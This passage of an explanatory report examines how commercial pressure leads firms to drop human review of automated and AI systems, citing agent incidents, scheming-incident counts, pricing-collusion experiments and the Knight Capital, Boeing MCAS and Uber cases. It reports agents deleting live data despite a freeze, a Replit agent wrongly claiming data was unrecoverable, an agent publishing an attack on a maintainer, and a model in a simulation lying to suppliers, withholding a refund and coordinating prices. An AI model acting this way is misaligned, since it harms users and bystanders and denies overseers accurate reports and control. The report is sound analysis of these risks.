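But those data come from the seller, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company could lose its database. They also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so part of the failure came from asking them too often. The test compared the automated check with people who were asked to approve each command, and a person who saw only the few riskiest actions might do much better.

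Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. If the safety systems had flagged sessions with the automated check 2.6 times as often as those with manual approval, both groups would have had the same rate of harm across all sessions.

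Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with artificial examples. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest models with malicious instructions succeeded while the check was on. But only 0.09% succeeded with neither the check nor human approval, so that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

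The effect of the change also depends on what users would otherwise have done. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting in a mode that skips approval. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards that mode. The check was an added safeguard for those engineers, but it may give less protection to a developer who used to read every prompt carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but a busy firm that leaves the default in place may never see that advice.

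### Deleted databases and an outage

An incident in which an unsupervised agent causes damage is, by itself, weak evidence about commercial incentives. It helps to ask whether the agent had more access than its task needed, whether someone left out a safeguard that would have been easy to add, and whether there is direct evidence of commercial pressure on the person who made that choice or observers only infer it.

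In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its output then wrongly stated that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

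The agent clearly had too much access. It was there to develop software and had no need to erase live records. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still delete data. Replit also lacked an inexpensive safeguard that is common in software engineering, automatic separation between development and live databases. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was introducing this. He also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and, according to NDTV, offered Lemkin a refund.

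Commercial pressure may explain the missing safeguard, but this is an inference. Replit sells to people who want working software quickly, and a second database makes a product more complicated. No public record shows anyone at Replit proposing the separation earlier and losing the argument over cost or speed, and the company may not have foreseen the problem. Its quick response shows that a firm can have good reason to fix a fault once a customer has publicised it, even when the customer bore most of the immediate damage.

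The evidence of pressure is stronger at Amazon, although Amazon disputes what happened. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a system in December 2025, and that it deleted and recreated the whole environment. A service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times also reported that Amazon's cloud division gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee described this outage and an earlier one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

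Amazon replied that the cause was human error in configuring access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual changes. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, that no customers enquired about it, and that the claim of a second outage affecting its cloud business was false. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

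According to both accounts, the permissions were too broad, and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon presents the broad permissions as an alternative to blaming the AI, but OWASP counts excessive permissions as a cause of excessive agency. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have made the same mistake manually. It also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but nobody outside the company has the figures to check this.

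The 80% target is direct evidence that Amazon pressed its developers to use AI. No one has produced evidence that a manager told these engineers to skip approval, or that they skipped it to meet the target. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping site and app. Nolan writes that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that CNBC found the reference had disappeared before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

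In another 2026 case, which involved no employer, an engineer named Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the software treated his live system as duplicates to be cleared away, and the agent destroyed it, along with a database holding years of course material. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much, and that letting it both plan and carry out the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. The agent had more access than the job needed, and the missing safeguard would have taken him a few moments of attention. But he was saving his own time and risking his own data, so this was a misjudgement and not an externality.

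Other people sometimes bear the loss. A software developer in Melbourne asked his personal agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and found that it had already cancelled the booking of the person at the front. According to ITWeb, the gym's booking software never checked whether a cancellation came from the person who had made the booking. Adding that check would have taken little work, and there is no sign that commercial pressure led anyone to leave it out. The flaw had probably existed for years without doing any harm.

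Contracts can also shift losses to people outside the firm that supplies the agent. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that providers often disclaim responsibility for the wider losses their agents cause, which leaves users uncompensated. They add that many organisations keep human review so that someone is accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. When a business customer cannot recover its losses from the supplier, it therefore has more reason to check the agent's work, and the supplier has less incentive to make the agent safe.

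### Counting incidents

A handful of cases cannot show whether such failures are becoming more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, has tried to find out by searching the social network X for posts with screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which reports the search, defines "scheming" as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. The search also covered related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

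The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. One AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored the rest on a nine-point scale, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, they had 698 incidents. To test the scoring, they compared it with two human experts' judgments on 52 posts. The model's scores matched the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts' judgments matched each other.

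The monthly count rose from 65 incidents to 319, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing discussion of the subject does not explain the whole increase. But the researchers did not know how many tasks agents performed. Anthropic said in its February study that the number of Claude Code users had doubled between January and mid-February, and reported in a later study that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. If each user also gave agents more work, the number of incidents could have risen fivefold without any agent becoming less reliable.

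Most were also minor or uncertain. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was fairly minor or there was some doubt about the post's credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to be cautious and mark down likely jokes and ordinary errors, but they accept that some fake or exaggerated reports may remain and that they may have counted some events twice or merged separate ones.

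The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free charting tool. When Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no request for anything like this. An agent can draft code without being able to publish articles about people, and having a person approve each post would have taken the owner little effort. As in the gym incident, someone other than the agent's owner suffered the consequences. The account contains no mention of commercial pressure.

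The Centre has continued to count incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government's AI Security Institute funds. ITWeb reports that in a later analysis the overall rise had levelled off, but higher-severity incidents had increased from 1.9 to 14.1 every 30 days. A few extra posts can change numbers that small a great deal, and a higher score on the original scale can reflect better evidence as well as worse behaviour.

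The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports over 300 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's count. It is an automatically generated summary that doesn't represent the organisation's official views. If the counting method has stayed the same, July may have been a return to an earlier level, since there were 319 incidents in the month to March 12.

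Eastern Eye (2026) reports a total of more than 1,600 incidents for 2026. The observatory expects its figures to be too low, because someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post about it on X. Most people who posted this year were software developers using AI at work. They can easily spot a deleted file, and many were dealing with damage to their own projects. Someone who receives a false payment demand, however, may not know that an agent sent it. The method is therefore least likely to capture incidents in which a firm saves money by not checking and someone else is harmed.

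## What happens when firms let AI systems trade, set prices and sell?

Stock-trading firms let software trade without human approval years before anyone built an agent on a language model. A firm that had a person approve each order would lose trades to faster rivals, so removing review is worth more in trading than almost anywhere else. When a system goes wrong, the damage shows within minutes, and regulators can use exchange records to reconstruct what each system did.

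### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its systems made trades in 45 minutes that cost the firm over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

The system was a router, conventional software that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without human approval. Its servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function.

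In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on August 1. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. A technician left the new code off one of the eight servers. When the programme began, the switch activated the old function on that server, which kept sending orders because it received no count of the shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders it produced over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

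Several simple checks were missing:

- Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation.
- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.
- The account that collected the stray trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.
- The main risk monitor sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.
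- An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but staff did not usually read such messages.

Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight needed an automatic limit that cut the router off, because people cannot approve 1,500 trades a second. The limit would have cost little and slowed no legitimate order, and an SEC rule already required brokers to have such controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, under 3% of what it had already lost, to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

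Some of the harm fell on others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some investors paid too much and others got a bargain. But Knight bore most of the loss and had a strong financial reason to prevent it. Ten months earlier it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and it had fixed only that fault. Knight had four weeks to prepare after the exchange's programme won approval on July 3, but the SEC did not blame haste. Knight seems to have misjudged a risk to itself, as Zillow did with its house-buying model.

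### Sensible systems that fail together

No single system malfunctioned in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. US regulators later found that a fund manager had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of stock-index futures, 75,000 contracts whose value follows the share market. To avoid swamping the market, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other to limit their own risk.

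Those resales counted as volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next. If the traders then passed the same contracts around until volume reached 200,000, the program would sell 18,000, even though no new buyer had arrived. Share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Each firm's rule made sense for that firm, and testing each system alone would not have exposed the problem.

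Exchanges then began to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast, and later replaced the pauses with price bands outside which no trade can take place. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule it had proposed before the crash, the one Knight later broke. These measures limit how much damage the systems can do before trading stops, but none of them requires a person to approve a trade.

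Regulators now have similar worries about AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned that firms using similar models might all trade the same way in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It presented these as possibilities and gave no example of an AI system causing a crisis on purpose. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported that national authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

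Knight was among the victims of its own accident, so it had a reason to prevent a repeat. A firm whose model profited from market stress would instead lose profit by checking the model more carefully. In the review rule, the firm's share of the loss would be negative. Suppose each $5,000 error in the account-changes example earned the firm $500. Reviewing a task would then cost the firm 30 cents in lost gains on top of the clerk's $2, so it would refuse review even if the clerk worked for free.

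### How software learns to charge more

Pricing is the clearest case of firms profiting from harm to their customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated market of four sellers, each with a product that costs $1 to supply. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, they all charge $1.33 and each earns about 8 cents per potential customer. A monopolist that owned all four would charge $2.05 and earn 20 cents per potential customer on each product. Under the market's demand formula, raising the price from $1.33 to $2.05 earns the sellers together 48 cents more per potential customer and leaves the customer 66 cents worse off.

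Separate firms find the higher price hard to maintain. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 earns 34 cents in that round, 14 cents more than before. But if the others respond by charging $1.33 for two rounds, the seller earns 12 cents less in each than before the cut, which outweighs the gain. If every seller expects this response, prices can stay high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

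Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can reach the same result. Their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error:

1. The program keeps a table of estimates. For each combination of prices in the last round, the table holds an estimate of the long-run profit from each price the program could charge next.
2. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks one at random to see what happens, but it does so less and less often.
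3. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the price it chose. The new estimate moves towards the profit just earned plus the best long-run profit it expects from the new situation, slightly discounted because it comes later.

Because of the third step, the program counts the later effects of a price cut as well as the immediate gain. If cuts tend to lead to rounds of low prices, its estimate of the value of cutting falls. A rival's program may learn that its best response to a cut is to cut too. In that case, the rival's program has learned to punish price cuts and the first program has learned to avoid them, although no programmer wrote either rule.

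In the basic experiment with two sellers, the programs earned roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds.

Critics doubt that programs would reach such high prices outside the laboratory. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can exploit a program that uses it. The high prices may also come from poor learning. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin, which suggests that the programs stop experimenting too early and found that forcing them to explore more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh also report that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar effect in a model stock market. Programs that lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck stopped trying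 them, and once all the programs traded cautiously, they all earned more than they would have under competition.

Customers pay the same high price whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or just learned badly. The remedy depends on the cause, because better software might fix bad learning, but software that plans ahead better could make punishment more effective. A firm that profits from its program's bad learning has little reason to correct it.

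### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues, who studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in a station's pricing, such as more frequent changes and faster responses to rivals. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, the researchers also used each brand's head-office decisions to predict which of its stations would adopt it.

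The most informative evidence comes from markets with only two stations, where margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software but did not change when only one did, according to a 2020 version of the study. Better forecasts of demand do not easily explain this pattern, because they would help a station whether or not its neighbour had the same software. Margins also took about a year to start rising, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not inspect how it set prices.

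Pricing software is spreading beyond petrol. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues that found repricing programs were widespread among Amazon sellers. Much of the competition there is therefore between programs.

### When language models set the price

A firm can use a language model without the long training that Q-learning requires. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions set long-run profit as the top priority and did not mention colluding or punishing rivals. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

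Prices rose above the competitive level in 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. When the model was instructed not to take actions that would undermine profitability, total profits were close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. GPT-4 already answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more, so the reminder added no new information. A manager could choose the more harmful instructions without any thought of collusion.

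To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes for mentions of price wars and found that most expressed a wish to avoid one. When they rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again, the model set substantially higher prices. Such sentences can therefore raise prices, but only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars, so they may explain only a small part of why prices stayed high. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

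Real competitors may buy their software from different suppliers, which could make tacit collusion harder. Lee tested this with cheap models from four developers in the four-seller market described above, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds each.

| All four sellers use | Share of the extra monopoly profit captured |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

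The GPT sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Buyers paid too much, and the sellers gained nothing because the high prices drove customers away. This harm was accidental, and a firm watching its profits would probably correct it. The Claude and Gemini sellers also harmed buyers, but their profits rose.

Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Of the mixed markets, only the one in which all four sellers used different models was significantly less collusive than the average market in which all four used the same model. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned the most. Lee used the cheapest version of each model with its reasoning set as low as possible, so the ranking may not hold for the models that a large retailer would buy.

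Language models can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Lee describes, two firms run by language models could each sell two products. Each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. In later experiments based on the same market, telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement system outside the models did.

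Having a person approve each price would not solve the problem either, because the reviewer would see a healthy profit and a price close to what competitors charge. The market discipline in Pinter's model doesn't help, since these agents serve their owners.

### Is it illegal?

Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement between firms, and it is not clear that two programs have made one when each learns to keep prices high. An agreement is easier to prove in some cases because the firms share a supplier and exchange information through it.

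RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that its recommendations used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them avoid competing. According to the complaint, landlords could set the software to accept its recommendations automatically. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement. Under it, RealPage would stop training its models on landlords' confidential data less than a year old, change features that limited rent cuts and accept a monitor, without admitting wrongdoing. New York and California passed laws in 2025 against some uses of shared pricing algorithms.

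The settlement limits what data the software may use, so it would not cover the sellers in the experiments, because they shared no confidential data. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, spoke about firms that use any kind of pricing AI in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote. He said that a company can't claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was telling firms to examine their systems, but his speech does not make high prices illegal when nobody has agreed to them.

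Lee's results imply that a court that punished whichever firm raised its price first would often punish the one that gained least. Secrecy also makes enforcement harder. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat disclosure as a way of communicating with rivals. Clients that follow this advice make it harder for outsiders to find out why their prices rose.

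### Training a model to win customers

When an AI system writes sales messages, the firm can gain from misleading its own customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win sales makes it less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions. For each product, another language model played 20 shoppers, who each compared two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches and, in one version, also trained them to predict the shoppers' comments.

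After the training with comments, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of contests against those of the untrained version. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%. A retailer that generated a million pitches could expect about 3,200 more misleading ones, but no individual shopper would see enough of them to notice a pattern. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material that the product description did not mention.

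El and Zou's sales results don't show that the false claims won the sales, although the researchers conclude that models become less honest as they compete more successfully. Under one form of training, Qwen's share of misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but it became barely better at selling, winning almost exactly half its contests. In the study's social media posts, Qwen's rate of false information nearly tripled to 4.79% after training with comments. Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts became more popular.

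The shoppers were simulated, but El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Nobody spent money or received a product. In a real shop, a buyer who found that the silicone case was plastic might return it and leave a bad review. Whether the lie was profitable would depend on how many buyers noticed and complained.

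### Telling a model to make money

An AI system that runs a whole business has more ways to cheat than one that only writes advertisements. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives a language model a vending-machine business with $500 in the bank. The model finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. In the first version, from February 2025, the main danger was incompetence. Even the better models had runs in which the business collapsed. In one, the model mistakenly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Failures like these would hurt only the owner, who would soon replace the model.

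A year later the models were much better at the job, but different problems appeared. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a second version of the simulation, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The model finished with about $8,000, a record at the time. It also promised a customer a refund and did not send it, gave suppliers false information to get better prices, and, in a version with several competitors, coordinated prices with rival machines. All three could raise the balance it had been told to maximise.

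The simulated customers could not dispute a card payment or sue, and few owners would give an employee such an open-ended instruction. The model's output also contained signs that it had recognised the business as a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers. The comparison between the two versions still matters for firms because an owner notices when an agent can't run the business, but has less reason to investigate one that brings in record profits.

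### Harmful choices that lose money

An AI system under commercial pressure may choose a harmful action even when a harmless one would earn more. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten language models act as investors in memes. In each round, the model read about a real news event, chose a meme and picked an online community to post it in. It earned "karma", points based on users' votes. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or spread a false claim about a public figure. The site removed harmful posts 30% of the time and fined the model when it did. The model knew that removal was possible.

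In the high-pressure version, the model had to reach a karma target or leave the simulation. All ten models chose memes labeled harmful more often in this version, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.1, the share rose from 39% to 61%. The label was broad, however, and when the researchers examined 380 of these choices, they judged 152 genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

A further test on three of the models measured each part of the pressure separately. Telling them to pursue karma aggressively made no clear difference, and neither did threatening language alone. Adding a rule that any model missing its target would be eliminated raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when the rule was calmly worded. This somewhat resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries were highest at firms that only just met their profit forecasts. A sales agent may therefore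 behave worse when it must reach a target to stay in use than when the firm asks it to sell as much as it can.

The harmful memes were usually worth less on average than harmless ones. If a harmless meme would earn 6 points, a harmful one of equal appeal would earn 6 points 70% of the time and lose 4 points 30% of the time, for an average of 3. In all 98 events tested, the best harmful meme was worth less on average than the best harmless one. When the ten models competed against each other, nine would have earned more by replacing their harmful choices with typical harmless ones. An owner who compared the results would want the model to stop choosing harmful memes.

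The models did not respond to the penalty as a profit-seeking owner would. They chose harmful posts no less often when told that the site would remove half of them instead of 30%. In the main experiment, models were more likely to choose a harmful meme just after a removal (63.3%) than after a round without one (34.5%). But models that often chose harmful memes also had most of the removals, so the difference doesn't show that a removal made any model more likely to choose them.

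Sakib and colleagues chose the removal rate themselves, and how often a harmful meme is worth as much as a harmless one depends heavily on it. At a 10% removal rate, the best harmful meme would have been worth at least as much as the best harmless one in 28 of the 98 events. If the site removed nothing, that number would rise to 59. An owner who would want the model to stop when the removal rate was 30% would often have a reason to let it continue when the site removed nothing, even though the memes would be just as harmful to the people they mocked.

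## What has happened when automation was given authority over people's safety?

Mistakes by an aircraft's flight controls or a driverless car can kill people, whereas a pricing program's mistakes cost them money. Fatal accidents also lead to official investigations, and investigators can obtain emails, test results and recordings that companies would otherwise keep private. Their reports are better evidence of why a company left out a check than surveys and press reports about AI agents in offices.

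### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The new model's larger, repositioned engines made it less stable in some conditions. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had one such sensor on each side, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

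The fullest account is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is often angry, but it cites internal documents for most of its main findings.

Boeing relied on pilots to correct any malfunction, yet most of them did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing also did not repeat its analysis of component failures after giving MCAS more control over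 the aircraft.

Boeing already had evidence that pilots might not react in time. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing found this out in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

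The commercial pressure on Boeing is unusually well documented. In December 2010 Airbus, its main rival, launched an aircraft with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new aircraft was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, told the company that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. One industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

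Airlines also wanted to avoid training their pilots in a simulator for the new model. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option to buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". That year, managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra check on airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

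The clause made a safeguard, additional pilot training, a direct expense for Boeing. Normally an airline pays to train its pilots, so a manufacturer with a complicated new system would have little reason to object to more training. Under this contract, Boeing would have lost money if it told the regulator something that made training seem necessary.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Poor maintenance and record-keeping contributed. On the previous day's flight, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the same problem and told the crew which switches to use, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. In March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded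 the 737 MAX three days later.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to share the documents recording the ten-second reaction. If that is true, following the rules did not ensure that the FAA had the same information as Boeing.

The US Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with defrauding the government. The company agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but a judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the department negotiated another that let Boeing avoid prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay a fine of $243.6 million, put $444.5 million into a fund for victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The judge who dismissed the charge said that the deal did not secure the accountability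 needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Boeing had told that court the company "deeply regrets" the crashes and had taken extraordinary steps to improve its processes. In September, Ryan (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, reported that the families would soon receive payments from the fund of about $1.28 million for each person killed.

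The 2025 deal totals more than $1.1 billion, nearly three times the most that the Southwest discount was likely to cost. Boeing also bore the cost of a grounding that had already lasted 18 months when the committee reported. With hindsight, Boeing would have saved money by fitting the safeguards, so it misjudged a risk to itself as well as to its passengers. But the people who made the decisions knew that the safeguards would cost money immediately, while any cost of omitting them was uncertain and would come later. Boeing gave the project's chief engineer restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. He later told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react.

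MCAS was fixed-rule software, not AI, so engineers could have worked out in advance what a failed sensor would make it do. The case is no guide to how often AI systems make mistakes, but it is relevant because a company could manage an AI agent the way Boeing managed MCAS. Boeing gave the software more authority after assessing its risks and did not assess them again. It also relied on pilots to catch the software's errors while it had a financial reason not to prepare them. A company would repeat the failure to reassess risks if it approved an agent that could only read its accounts, later let it make payments, and kept relying on the original security review.

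### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

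Uber's system controlled the car, a modified Volvo, at speeds of up to 45 mph. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, but never identified her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported that it first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

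Two automatic safeguards could have reduced the danger. Volvo had fitted the car with emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's system could brake hard to avoid a crash, but if a crash was unavoidable, it left the person in the driver's seat to brake hard and reduce the force of the impact.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path to see what its own braking system would have done. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in showing its product worked, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

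Uber and Volvo said the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system would take priority. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, both systems could run together. The problem was real, but Uber could have solved it by spending more time on it before putting the cars on public roads.

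That left the human operator as the last safeguard, and Uber had weakened that safeguard too. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to simplify the recording. The operator in Tempe had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked back at the road about one second before the impact. Police tests suggested that an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg from more than 600 feet away.

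The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for failing to assess risks properly, supervise operators or guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that usually works. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. During the same months, its managers removed the second person despite this evidence that operators were not always watching. They checked videos from inside the cars only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos.

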